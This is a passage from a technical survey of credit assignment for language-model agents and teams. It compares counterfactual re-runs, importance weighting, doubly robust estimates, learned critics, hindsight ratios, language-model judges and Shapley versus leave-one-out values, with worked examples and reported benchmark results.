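| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

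The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and nine others work on it afterwards. Its possible messages lead to almost the same chance of success, so there is very little difference between them to rank. The figures somewhat overstate how reliable the scores are, because they leave out decision points where every alternative had the same average in one of the halves. They also don't measure reliability for agents later in the chain.

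### How C3 performed

Chen and colleagues checked the scores against a more precise reference that used 16 new continuations for each alternative. They used a two-agent team in which one agent writes a plan for solving a mathematics problem and the other writes the solution. With four continuations for each alternative, C3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two separate references of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest agreement one could expect.

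A critic trained on C3's own continuations from 400 other decision points reached only 0.29. Doubling or quadrupling the data did not close the gap. The critic was a small model, though, and it needed no continuations at the decision points it scored. The test shows that a few re-runs agree with many, but the reference shares C3's assumption that the trace is the whole state, so the test couldn't have revealed an error caused by hidden state.

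Chen and colleagues then used the scores to train the two-agent team. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a learned critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. All three started from Qwen3-4B and used eight outcomes per problem. With answers limited to 512 tokens, C3 solved 82.8% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. On three other problem sets, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were too small or too uncertain to count as a gain.

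The improvement was also much smaller when each message could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The untrained model already solved 88.5% of MATH500 under that limit, and training with C3 raised this to 89.5%. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it. C3 raised the average score across four sets of problems from 63.0 to 65.3, while MAPPO raised it to 64.2. However, this experiment trained only one model per method. MAGRPO's training broke down towards the end, and its final model solved 1.9% of MATH500.

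C3 needed 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in this experiment, even though it re-runs every alternative. For each problem, it samples two plans and four solutions to each plan. The four solutions continue their plan and are also alternatives to one another, so C3 can use the same outcomes to score both agents. This takes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate two-agent runs. In a three-agent team, C3 needed 32% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. Chen and colleagues did not train larger teams or teams that used tools.

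### Re-running an agent that uses tools

A programming agent changes files, so re-running it from a decision point requires restoring those files as well as its conversation. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from snapshots of its whole working environment. They call an environment forkable if any sequence of actions has the same probability of each result in the restored copy as in the original. To get close to this, they re-ran each candidate task three times and kept only those that behaved consistently, which left 3,472 tasks for training.

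The method selects up to four steps in each run, favoring those where the model was uncertain and the action could change something, such as editing a file. At each step, it inserts one different action, lets the agent finish once, and subtracts the new outcome from the original one. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the score can only be −1, 0 or +1. If each outcome has variance σ² = 0.25, the score's standard deviation is 0.71, so a single score is a poor estimate of the action's effect. Training can still use such scores because it averages over thousands of runs.

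The baseline also differs from C3's, because the new action must not be the one the agent originally took. The baseline for reproducing the bug would therefore include only patching and rewriting. If those two keep their usual proportions, they succeed 28% of the time, and reproducing scores +0.42 instead of +0.21. In general, this kind of score is the advantage divided by the probability that the agent would have done something else. It has the right sign, but it exaggerates the importance of actions that the agent nearly always takes.

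Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with these scores and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 41.7% of them, compared with 36.4% after ordinary GRPO training on the same number of runs. The re-runs increased GPU time from 188 to 321 hours. When GRPO training ran for as long as the new method, the model solved 36.7%, so the extra computing time alone explains little of the gain.

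Another experiment tested whether the benefit came from the scores or just from having more runs to learn from. A control method made the same kind of re-runs but used them to replace the original run whenever a re-run did better. With equal, smaller budgets, the control solved 34.4% of the problems and scoring solved 36.2%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

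Re-running can also help find where a failed run went wrong. Shah's Causal Agent Replay can make five kinds of change at a step: resample the action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the history, or switch to a different model. To find the cause of a failure, it uses the simplest change, resampling the action at one step. It then lets the agent continue many times and measures how much less often the run fails.

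The step with the largest effect isn't necessarily the cause. Suppose Shah's customer-support agent decides to give the improper refund 60% of the time and always carries out that decision. Redrawing the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the earlier order lookup lowers it just as much, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Redrawing the call that issues the refund leaves the rate at 100%.

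Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling the action still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision.

This rule can give different results depending on the number of re-runs. Suppose that redrawing the final confirmation message gives the agent a 5% chance of noticing its mistake and reversing the refund. With 20 re-runs, the interval will usually include zero, and the rule will correctly identify the decision. With 500, the interval will almost certainly exclude zero, and the rule will identify the confirmation instead. Setting a minimum effect size would avoid this.

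Shah tested the method on small artificial systems in which he had planted the cause. In a three-step system whose middle step decided the outcome, the method identified that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. In another system, which failed only if two steps both went wrong, the steps' separate effects added up to more than their combined effect. Judging from Shah's figures, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step, which means redrawing the later one too, lowers the failure rate by 0.91, and redrawing only the later step lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the two steps together can account for only 0.91.

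Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of steps, divided the credit almost equally between the two steps, at 0.44 and 0.45. A third, irrelevant step received about 0, and the total was 0.909. These tests show that the calculations work when the structure is simple and known, but not how often the method finds the right step in a long run by a real agent.

### Giving both runs the same luck

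Much of the noise in these comparisons comes from random choices after the decision point. For example, one run may happen to pick a good search query while the other doesn't. Shah notes that giving both runs the same random draws would help isolate a step's effect, but he leaves this for later because the texts of the two runs soon diverge. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do it, called TWICE, for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents.

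A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. One way to sample from it is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. TWICE saves the random numbers from the original run, inserts a different action, and reuses the numbers for everything that follows, so the new run differs from the original only because of the changed action.

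Suppose one action succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%. With independent luck, the worse action will succeed while the better one fails in about 20% of comparisons (0.45 × 0.45). With perfectly shared luck, the two outcomes will differ in only 10% of comparisons, always in favour of the better action.

In practice, the luck is only partly shared, because the two runs read different texts and may write different amounts. TWICE labels each random number by its turn, its line and its position in the line, so if one run writes a longer search query, both runs use the same random numbers again from the next line. Sharing luck multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, so 43% of the variance remained. With a single random seed for the whole run, ρ was 0.29. A lower ρ makes the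 scores noisier but doesn't bias them.

The scores were tested against the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, estimated from 128 re-runs each. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, TWICE gave the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the method of Li and colleagues, which uses independent luck. Part of this improvement comes from ties, which give no sign at all. During training, 71% of TWICE's comparisons were ties, compared with 48% with independent luck. But when there was a difference, TWICE's sign was right about three times as often as it was wrong, compared with about 1.4 times with independent luck.

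After training with TWICE, a 3-billion-parameter model answered an average of 42.7% of questions correctly across seven question sets. It reached 40.3% with Li and colleagues' method at the same budget and 37.4% with GRPO. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but doubling the number of ordinary GRPO runs raised GRPO's result only to 38.1%.

Sharing randomness between the two runs helps most when the two actions have similar effects. For decisions with an advantage above 0.4 or below −0.4, ρ was only 0.21 because the runs soon diverged, but effects that large are easier to detect anyway. TWICE also requires control over how the model samples its tokens, which C3 does not.

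### Costs and actions that cannot be replayed

Scoring every action in a long run this way would take a great deal of compute. For a programming run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, sampling 120 continuations at every turn would produce 7,680 continuations. Each would be about half as long as the original run on average, for a total of roughly 500 million tokens.

This is why the methods for single agents score only some of the steps. Li and colleagues improved their result by 5.3 percentage points when they scored up to four steps per run, and by only 5.6 when they scored up to 16. TWICE chooses steps at random but favours those where a re-run takes little compute and is likely to end differently. It then divides each score by the probability of choosing that step, which keeps the scores right on average. Li and colleagues don't make this correction, so their training gives some kinds of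 steps more weight than others.

Restoring the environment can also add too much overhead. In a smaller experiment with a fixed budget, Li and colleagues increased the overhead of taking snapshots, restoring them and re-running. At the normal overhead, their method solved 36.2% of the problems, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. It solved 34.8% at twice the overhead and lost its advantage at four times the overhead, where it solved 33.2%. They ran each overhead level only once.

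Some actions can't be replayed safely. Re-running the customer-support agent 30 times with real tools could issue 30 refunds. The same problem arises with sending emails, placing orders and deleting data that has no backup. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses imitations that return a prepared answer. The scores are then only as accurate as the imitations. If an imitation always confirms the refund, the re-runs won't show that the real payment system would have blocked it.

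People can't be reset to the decision point. Once a customer has read an agent's message, nobody can find out how that customer would have reacted if they had read a different one first. A team can use a language model to play the customer, but the re-run then measures the action's effect on the simulated customer rather than the real one.

Simulators are much easier to restore. Surio and colleagues also used TWICE in ALFWorld, a simulated household where researchers can use re-runs to audit other scoring methods too. Live web searches are in between in difficulty. If the results are saved, a repeated search returns the same pages, but a new search goes to the live web, which may have changed since the original run.

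## Estimating the difference when the run cannot be repeated

When an evaluator cannot repeat a run, they have to estimate what would have happened had the agent acted differently, using records of other runs or a model's prediction. Both methods need assumptions that re-running avoids, and a wrong assumption can produce a score that looks precise but is inaccurate.

### Randomized choices and logged probabilities

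The safest substitute for repeating a run is to choose the action at random. If a customer-support agent flips a coin to decide whether to offer a refund or a replacement, the customers who get each offer are alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the marginal impact of a refund relative to a replacement.

But agents usually choose actions for a reason, and then the raw averages can be misleading. Suppose an agent handles 500 easy tasks, which succeed 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which succeed 30% of the time. On each task it takes either action a or action b, and neither affects whether the task succeeds. The agent takes a on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones.

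| Tasks | Took a | Successes with a | Took b | Successes with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 450 | 135 |
| All | 500 | 420 | 500 | 180 |

The raw success rate is 0.84 for a and 0.36 for b. The difference of 0.48 has a standard error below 0.03, so it would pass a routine significance test even though the true effect is zero.

Inverse-probability weighting removes the error by weighting each case by one divided by the probability of the action taken. An easy task on which the agent took a counts 1/0.9 times, and a hard one counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. The weighted successes for a are 405/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 600 out of 1,000 tasks. For b they are 45/0.1 + 135/0.9, which is also 600, so both actions score 0.60. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) studies this method for problems such as choosing which advertisement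 to show, where a website never learns whether a visitor would have clicked on a different advertisement.

Zhang gives two conditions for comparing actions using logs. Each action must have some chance of being taken in every situation. Among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action must also be unrelated to how well either action would have worked.

A language-model agent's action depends only on the text it reads and on random sampling, so it can meet the second condition if the log contains everything the model read, including retrieved memory and hidden instructions. The first condition is easier to break. In the earlier example of the hidden fact, the agent always took action 1 when the fact was true, so adding the fact to the log would not help. Software that always picks the model's most likely token causes the same problem.

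Even with random sampling, the exact wording of a message is too improbable to use for weighting. If a message has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole message has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Weighting is practical for choices from a short menu, such as which tool to call or whether to involve a human. The software should record the probability of each choice when the agent makes it, since reconstructing it later adds another source of error.

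Uneven probabilities make the estimate noisier. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between a and b is 0.049 if the agent chooses between them with a 50/50 split, 0.082 with a 90/10 split, and 0.246 with a 99/1 split. Matching the precision of the 50/50 split with a 99/1 split would take about 25 times as many tasks. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. In the example, a cap of 5 gives 0.525 for a and 0.375 for b, a false effect of 0.15.

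Checking the weights can reveal wrong probabilities. For each action, the weights should add up to the number of tasks, both overall and within any group of tasks. If someone wrongly assumes that the agent had a 50% chance of choosing a on every task, the weights for a still add up to 1,000 overall, but the estimates return to 0.84 and 0.36. Checking each group separately reveals the mistake, because the weights for a add up to 900 on the 500 easy tasks and 100 on the 500 hard ones.

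Weighting one decision in a run requires only one probability, provided the agent carries on as usual afterwards. Estimating how a different policy would perform over a whole run requires dividing the new policy's probability of each logged action by the old policy's, then multiplying these ratios across all steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, the run gets a weight of 1,024. Dudík and colleagues avoid this problem by studying tasks that arrive independently of earlier actions. They contrast these tasks with medical treatment, where today's drug affects the patient's condition at the next visit.

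### Adding an outcome model

An outcome model predicts the result from the situation and the action. An evaluator could compare the model's predictions for a and b without using the weights, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method. The predictions have little random noise, but their errors carry over into the score. The model also fits best for situations and actions that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the evaluator needs to compare.

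A doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

V(a) = average over all tasks of [ r̂(x, a) + (1/p) · (R − r̂(x, a)) ]

Here x is the situation, r̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a, R is the observed outcome and p is the agent's probability of taking a. The second term is zero on tasks where the agent did not take a.

Suppose a poor model ignores difficulty and predicts the raw averages, 0.84 for a and 0.36 for b, on every task. For a, the observed results are 0.06 above the prediction on easy tasks and 0.54 below it on hard ones. With correct weights, easy and hard tasks count equally, so the average correction is −0.24 and the estimate is 0.60. For b, the correction is +0.24, which also gives 0.60.

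A good model can correct for wrong probabilities in the same way. If it predicts 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones, its errors average zero under any weights that depend only on difficulty, and both estimates are again 0.60. If the model and the probabilities are both wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a prediction is too high by Δ and the true probability is k times the assumed one. The expected error is Δ(1 − k), which is zero when either the prediction is right (Δ = 0) or the probability is right (k = 1). A prediction that is 0.1 too high and a true probability 20% below the assumed one give an expected error of 0.02.

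A good outcome model also reduces noise, because the weights then magnify only the part of each outcome that the model couldn't predict. With the correct model and the 90/10 split, the standard error falls from 0.082 to 0.041, which would otherwise take four times as many tasks. Dudík and colleagues assume that the model isn't fitted to the tasks it helps to evaluate, so a team has to fit the model on one part of its log and estimate the difference on another.

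All these figures are averages, so they can show that refunds keep more customers than replacements do, but not whether a refund kept a particular customer.

### Learned critics

Training needs a score for every action, and researchers often get it from a critic. Foerster and colleagues developed COMA, which uses a critic to score each member of a team, before language-model agents existed. They tested it on groups of units fighting in the video game StarCraft. Each unit acts only on information about its own surroundings, while the critic uses information about the whole battlefield and is needed only during training. Each unit's score is the aristocrat utility, calculated as the critic's predicted future reward for the action taken minus its average prediction over the unit's possible actions. One pass through the critic gives a prediction for every action open to one agent while the others'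 actions stay fixed. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs instead of 100,000, one for each combination of the agents' actions.

Language-model agents have too many possible actions to evaluate each one, so their critics usually predict the chance of success from the text so far, and a step's score is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.49 to 0.70 after the agent reproduces the bug, the step scores +0.21. When the prediction is also based on the tool's reply, the score includes luck, such as an unusually clear error message.

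Many critics learn partly from their own predictions. After each step, the training procedure moves the earlier prediction towards the reward received plus the critic's prediction of later rewards. Castellini and colleagues point out that errors can spread this way and the targets keep shifting as the critic changes. They instead learn the immediate reward function from observed rewards, which is an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets.

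They also use the learned model only to estimate the average, which they subtract from the reward the team actually received. Suppose a model of the bug-fixing task predicts success rates of 0.6 for reproducing the bug, 0.6 for patching and 0.1 for a rewrite, when the true rates are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted average is 0.50. If both terms come from the model, as in COMA, patching scores +0.10, which has the wrong sign. If the first term is the real outcome, patching scores −0.10 on average, close to its true −0.09. But each single score is then either +0.5 or −0.5, so using the real outcome reduces bias but adds noise.

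Predictions are least reliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, and overall accuracy can hide this. In the example, the predicted average of 0.50 is almost exactly right, but the prediction for patching is off by 0.2. Comparing predicted with observed success for each kind of action separately reveals the error. Even a critic trained on C3's own continuations ranked alternatives much less accurately than a few re-runs did.

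### A model of what a change would cost

*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned outcome model to a data-analysis agent in use at a large e-commerce company. The agent answers questions by searching for information and querying databases. When the accumulated results no longer fit in the agent's context window, a small separate policy decides what fraction of each tool's output to keep. If the policy cuts something the agent needs later, the agent calls the tool again, which may use more tokens than the cut saved.

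A session contains many such decisions and only one final result. To score each decision, TRACER uses an outcome model that predicts repeated calls, total tokens and the chance of success from features of all the outputs and the fractions kept. It changes one output's fraction to 1, leaves the others alone and compares the predictions:

score = value of the tokens saved − (predicted cost with the chosen fraction − predicted cost with everything kept)

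A positive score favours cutting that output. The outcome model's predictions are uninformative at first, so its scores have no weight in the first 20 training sessions and rise to full weight over the next ten. Throughout training, each output also receives an equal share of the measured penalty for repeated calls, which provides a rough signal even if the model's predictions are useless.

When a language model summarized the outputs, the agent answered 81.0% of held-out questions correctly with these scores and 76.2% without them. The scores raised accuracy by 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points with two other ways of shortening text. To check the scores, Lin and colleagues restored saved sessions and ran the agent with the chosen fraction of the output and with all of it. Predicted and measured cost differences had a rank correlation of 0.66 and agreed in sign 84% of the time. Each measurement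 averaged only three pairs of runs, so measurement noise must explain some of the disagreement. A team that can restore only a few of its sessions can use them to run the same test on a model meant for the rest.

Lin and colleagues claim no formal causal guarantee, and two features of the design could distort the scores. First, the policy mostly keeps around half to two-thirds of each output, so the outcome model has few examples of full retention, which it uses as a baseline. Second, the predicted cost includes repeated calls and tokens but not success. If a cut makes the agent give a wrong answer without calling the tool again, the cut counts as a saving in this part of the score and is penalized only through the session's overall result.

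### Credit in hindsight

A critic predicts forward from an action to its outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work out how much likelier it makes the action look. They divide the action's probability among runs with that outcome by its probability under the policy. For successful runs in the bug-fixing example, the calculation is:

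| First action | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs | Hindsight ratio | Ratio × 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| Patch from the error message | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Multiplying the ratio by the average chance, 0.49, therefore gives each action's chance of success. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity for language-model agents. An action's advantage is its chance of success minus the average, which equals 0.49 × (ratio − 1).

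An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit, even in a lucky run. This can make scores much less noisy than the outcome itself. In one version of the method, an action scores 1 − 1/ratio in a successful run and 0 in a failed run. Reproducing the bug then scores +0.30 in the 70% of runs that succeed, which averages +0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for the outcome. Scores for harmful actions are noisier than the outcome. A rewrite scores −3.9 in the one run in ten that succeeds, so its score has a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.30 for the outcome.

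Looking backwards doesn't remove confounding. In the example of easy and hard tasks, action a accounts for half of all choices but 420 of the 600 successes, so its ratio is 1.4 even though the action has no effect. Among easy tasks alone, a accounts for 90% of choices and 90% of successes, so the ratio is correctly 1. The history therefore has to include whatever made the task easy.

Counting shares is impossible when nearly every action is a unique piece of text. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a second model to predict the action from the situation and the result. *GraphHCA* does not need this model in tasks where each action leads to exactly one next state. It pools several runs of the same task, merges identical states and estimates the chance of success from each. If a click leads from a web page with a 0.4 chance of success to one with a 0.6 chance, the click has a ratio of 1.5. The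 method assumes that only the current state matters, not how the agent got there. It also gives no step-level score when only one recorded step leaves a state. If a large proportion of steps have no score for this reason, the pooled runs overlap too little.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that gets the hindsight probability from the agent's own language model. HCAPO adds the successful final state to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to the action it took, averaged over the action's tokens. The model generates no new text, so this step takes only about 8% of training time.

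The exact ratio would divide the action's hindsight probability by its probability before the result was known. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight probability of all the steps in the run, which can rank two steps in the wrong order. Suppose a routine step has a probability of 0.95 both with and without the result, so its true ratio is 1. A useful step rises from 0.2 to 0.5 once the model sees the result, so its true ratio is 2.5. In a run with only these two steps, the average is 0.725, and HCAPO gives the routine step 1.31 and the useful one 0.69. HCAPO sets negative hindsight scores in successful runs to zero, so the useful step would keep its ordinary credit for the success, but the routine step could still earn more.

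HCAPO then multiplies each ratio by the run's outcome, rescales the result and adds it to the ordinary GRPO score. If failure counts as 0, every step of a failed run gets the same hindsight value, so the method cannot locate the mistake. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO reached 91.4% success in ALFWorld, a simulated household, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may judge past actions poorly and that a prompt containing the result differs from what the agent normally reads.

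For question answering, Mukherjee and colleagues use another stand-in for the ratio. They measure how much a turn, including any search results it returns, raises the model's probability of the reference answer. A page that mentions the right name could raise that probability without supporting the answer.

When the search can be repeated, TreeHCA also uses this score to choose which alternatives to continue. This favors high-scoring alternatives, so each one has to be weighted inversely to its probability of being chosen. If two alternatives score 3 and 1, TreeHCA continues the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Weights of 2/3 and 2 would make each count for half on average. The weights TreeHCA uses in training only approximate this correction.

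### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads the trace and scores the actions in it. Zhang notes that this approach has no direct counterpart in older reinforcement learning. A judge needs no earlier runs of the same task, which makes it attractive for new or rare tasks.

To estimate marginal impact, the evaluator gives the judge the task, the trace up to the decision point and the action, then asks for the probability that the agent will succeed. The evaluator asks again with a different action, or with no action chosen yet, and subtracts the second estimate from the first. A perfect judge would give 0.40 after the decision to patch and 0.49 before any choice, so the decision would score −0.09.

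The judge has to predict what this particular agent would do next. A capable judge might give reproducing the bug a high score because the judge itself would know how to use the output, even though the agent under evaluation would ignore it. Showing the judge some of the agent's other runs can help, but it gives up part of the advantage of needing no data.

The final result can also bias the judge. If the judge is shown that a run succeeded, it may score every step highly, which would recreate the problem of giving each action the score of the whole run. Cutting the trace off after the action prevents this. An evaluator who wants to show the judge the full trace can test for this bias by attaching a false result to the same steps and checking whether the early scores change.

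Averaging a judge's answers to repeated requests reduces random variation but leaves any error the answers share. If the true value for patching is 0.40 and the judge's estimates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 100 estimates has a standard error of only 0.01 but is still about 0.20 too high.

Zhang treats judges, critics and hindsight ratios as proxies until someone has compared them with re-runs or other interventions. When re-runs are impossible, randomized choices can provide the comparison. The judge can serve as the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate. It predicts the result of both actions on every task, and its weighted errors are used to correct the average predictions. This corrects the estimated average difference between two actions, such as refunds and replacements, but not the judge's score for one action in one run, so it is of little use for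 finding the mistake that caused a particular failure.

| Method | Data needed | Main bias | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Logged situations, actions, probabilities and outcomes | Wrong probabilities, or missing facts that affected the choice | Large weights on rare actions |
| Doubly robust estimate | The same log and an outcome model | Errors in both the probabilities and the model | Unpredictable outcomes with large weights |
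| Learned critic, as in COMA | Many runs of the current policy | Wrong predictions for rarely taken actions | The limited set of runs used for training |
| Learned reward model with observed rewards | Actions and rewards from many runs | Effects on later situations that the subtraction removes | The luck in each observed reward |
| Outcome model, as in TRACER | Logged sessions with varied choices | Predictions for a baseline that rarely occurs in the log | Random differences between sessions |
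| Hindsight ratio from pooled runs | Several runs through the same states | Differences in history that merging hides | Few visits to each state |
| Hindsight ratio from a prompted model, as in HCAPO | Successful runs and the model's token probabilities | Using the run's average in place of the action's original probability | The wording of actions and prompts |
| Language-model judge | The trace | Wrong expectations about what the agent would do next | Variation between repeated answers |

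## Dividing credit among actions that depend on one another

When agents depend on one another, their marginal impacts usually don't add up to the team's result. Suppose a searcher looks for documents, a solver writes an answer and a checker corrects it. Every group without the solver fails, because nobody writes an answer. The solver succeeds 40% of the time alone, 70% with the searcher, 50% with the checker and 80% with both.

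A member's leave-one-out value is the whole team's outcome minus the team's outcome without that member. The table also gives each member's Shapley value, which is the member's average contribution over all orders of assembling the team.

| Member | Team's success without it | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (A) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Solver (B) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
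| Checker (C) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The leave-one-out values count part of the success twice, so they add up to 1.2 even though the team succeeds only 80% of the time. Of the 0.8, the solver achieves 0.4 alone. Another 0.3 requires both the searcher and the solver, and the last 0.1 requires both the checker and the solver. Removing either the searcher or the solver loses the 0.3, so both get credit for all of it.

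The total of the leave-one-out values can also be too low. If each of two searchers would always find the one document a task needs, removing either one doesn't change the outcome. Both therefore get a value of 0, even though together they achieve an outcome of 1.

### The Shapley value

To calculate Shapley values, an evaluator adds the members one at a time, credits each with the change in the outcome when it joins, and averages that credit over every possible order. In the example, the searcher adds 0.3 if it joins after the solver and nothing if it joins before. Each happens in three of the six orders, so the searcher's average is 0.15. This method divides each joint gain equally between the members who produce it. The solver gets its own 0.4, half of the 0.3 and half of the 0.1. The two interchangeable searchers get half each, because each joins first, and so finds the document, in half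 of the orders.

For a team of n members, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include member i. Here |S| is the size of the group, v is the group's average outcome, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list four properties that together single out the Shapley value, a result they take from the economist H. Peyton Young:

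- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Invariance: a member who contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally get equal shares.
- Contribution monotonicity: a member's share depends only on its own marginal contributions and doesn't fall when they rise.

The first three properties alone also allow an equal split among everyone who contributes something, which would give each member of the example team 0.27. The fourth rules this out because, if the checker improved, an equal split would raise the searcher's share even though the searcher added no more than before.

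### Choosing a number for a decision

Dropping the searcher would reduce the team's success by 0.3, but the searcher's Shapley value is only 0.15. Suppose running the searcher costs as much as 0.2 of a success is worth. The team should then keep it, although comparing the cost with the Shapley value suggests dropping it. Leave-one-out values can mislead when a team drops several members. Each of the two interchangeable searchers scores 0 because the other can replace it, but the team would lose everything by dropping both.

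Choosing a rule for payments is harder. A client who pays leave-one-out values pays for 1.2 successes and gets 0.8. Shapley values make the payments match the result, but they also weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose the searcher can raise success by 0.1 in every group that includes the solver, at a cost of 0.07 to itself. The team gains, but the searcher's Shapley value rises by only 0.05, less than its cost, because the solver gets the other half. The searcher's leave-one-out value rises by the full 0.1, as a difference reward would. But the solver's leave-one-out value also rises by 0.1, so the client pays an extra 0.2 for an improvement worth 0.1.

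Leave-one-out and Shapley values can also lead agents to choose different projects. Suppose four agents can do either a joint job worth 10, which needs all of them, or separate jobs worth 4 each. In the joint job, each agent has a leave-one-out value of 10 and a Shapley value of 2.5. If all four can switch together, comparing the Shapley value with 4 leads them to the better choice, the separate jobs, which are worth 16 in total. But if only one agent switches, the team loses 10 and gains 4, so an agent that can't count on the others to switch should use the leave-one-out value.

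Shapley values also depend on what counts as one agent. The team's success rate is 0.8 in each of these arrangements:

| Who does the searching | Combined share for search | Solver's share | Checker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A query writer and a page reader, both necessary | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Two interchangeable searchers | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

When interchangeable agents split credit equally, an owner can get more of it by registering copies of its agent. If two suppliers each provide one interchangeable searcher, each supplier gets half the credit. If one of them registers a second copy of its searcher, it gets two thirds, because it now owns two of the three equal shares. Giving each owner a single share removes the advantage, provided the evaluator knows who owns which agent.

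| Decision | Suitable number |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop one member | Its leave-one-out value minus its cost |
| Drop several members | The team's outcome minus its outcome without all of them |
| Add a member | The gain from adding it to the existing team, minus its cost |
| Divide a fixed payment | Shapley values, with one share per owner |
| Improve what a member writes | The advantage of one message over others it could have written |

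### The cost of evaluating every group

Exact Shapley values require testing every non-empty group of team members, and a team of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 such groups. There are 7 groups for three members, 31 for five, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Leave-one-out values require only n + 1 groups. If each group needs 100 runs, a ten-member team takes 102,300 runs for exact Shapley values and 1,100 for leave-one-out values.

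Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, prove that for teams of four or more, Shapley values cannot in general be determined from only the results of each member alone, the team without each member, and the whole team. In a team of four, those measurements leave out all six pairs, and each pair's result affects the shares. If the members' contributions add up, though, all the rules give the same shares and evaluating more groups is unnecessary.

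The usual solution is to sample random orders. Each order of n members requires the success rates of at most n groups, so 100 orders of a twenty-member team require at most 2,000. The searcher's contribution is either 0 or 0.3 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.015 if the groups' success rates are known exactly.

The contributions in any single order add up to the team's full result, so a correct total doesn't mean that an evaluator has sampled enough orders. An evaluator that sampled only the order searcher, checker, solver would get the correct total of 0.8 but give all of it to the solver.

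### Training with leave-one-out credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method that is named after Shapley values but gives workers leave-one-out credit. One language model serves as both the planner, which breaks a question into subtasks, and the workers, which carry them out with tools such as web search. SHARP hides one worker's report, has the planner answer without it, and subtracts the new result from the original. The difference is that worker's credit, which SHARP adds to the shared result with equal weight, along with a small reward for valid tool calls.

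The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. In a successful run, that average is the fraction of workers whose removal would make the answer wrong. This part of the reward therefore discourages double-checking. A planner that sends out one indispensable worker gets full credit, but if it sends two workers to confirm the same fact, it gets none, because either report would have been enough.

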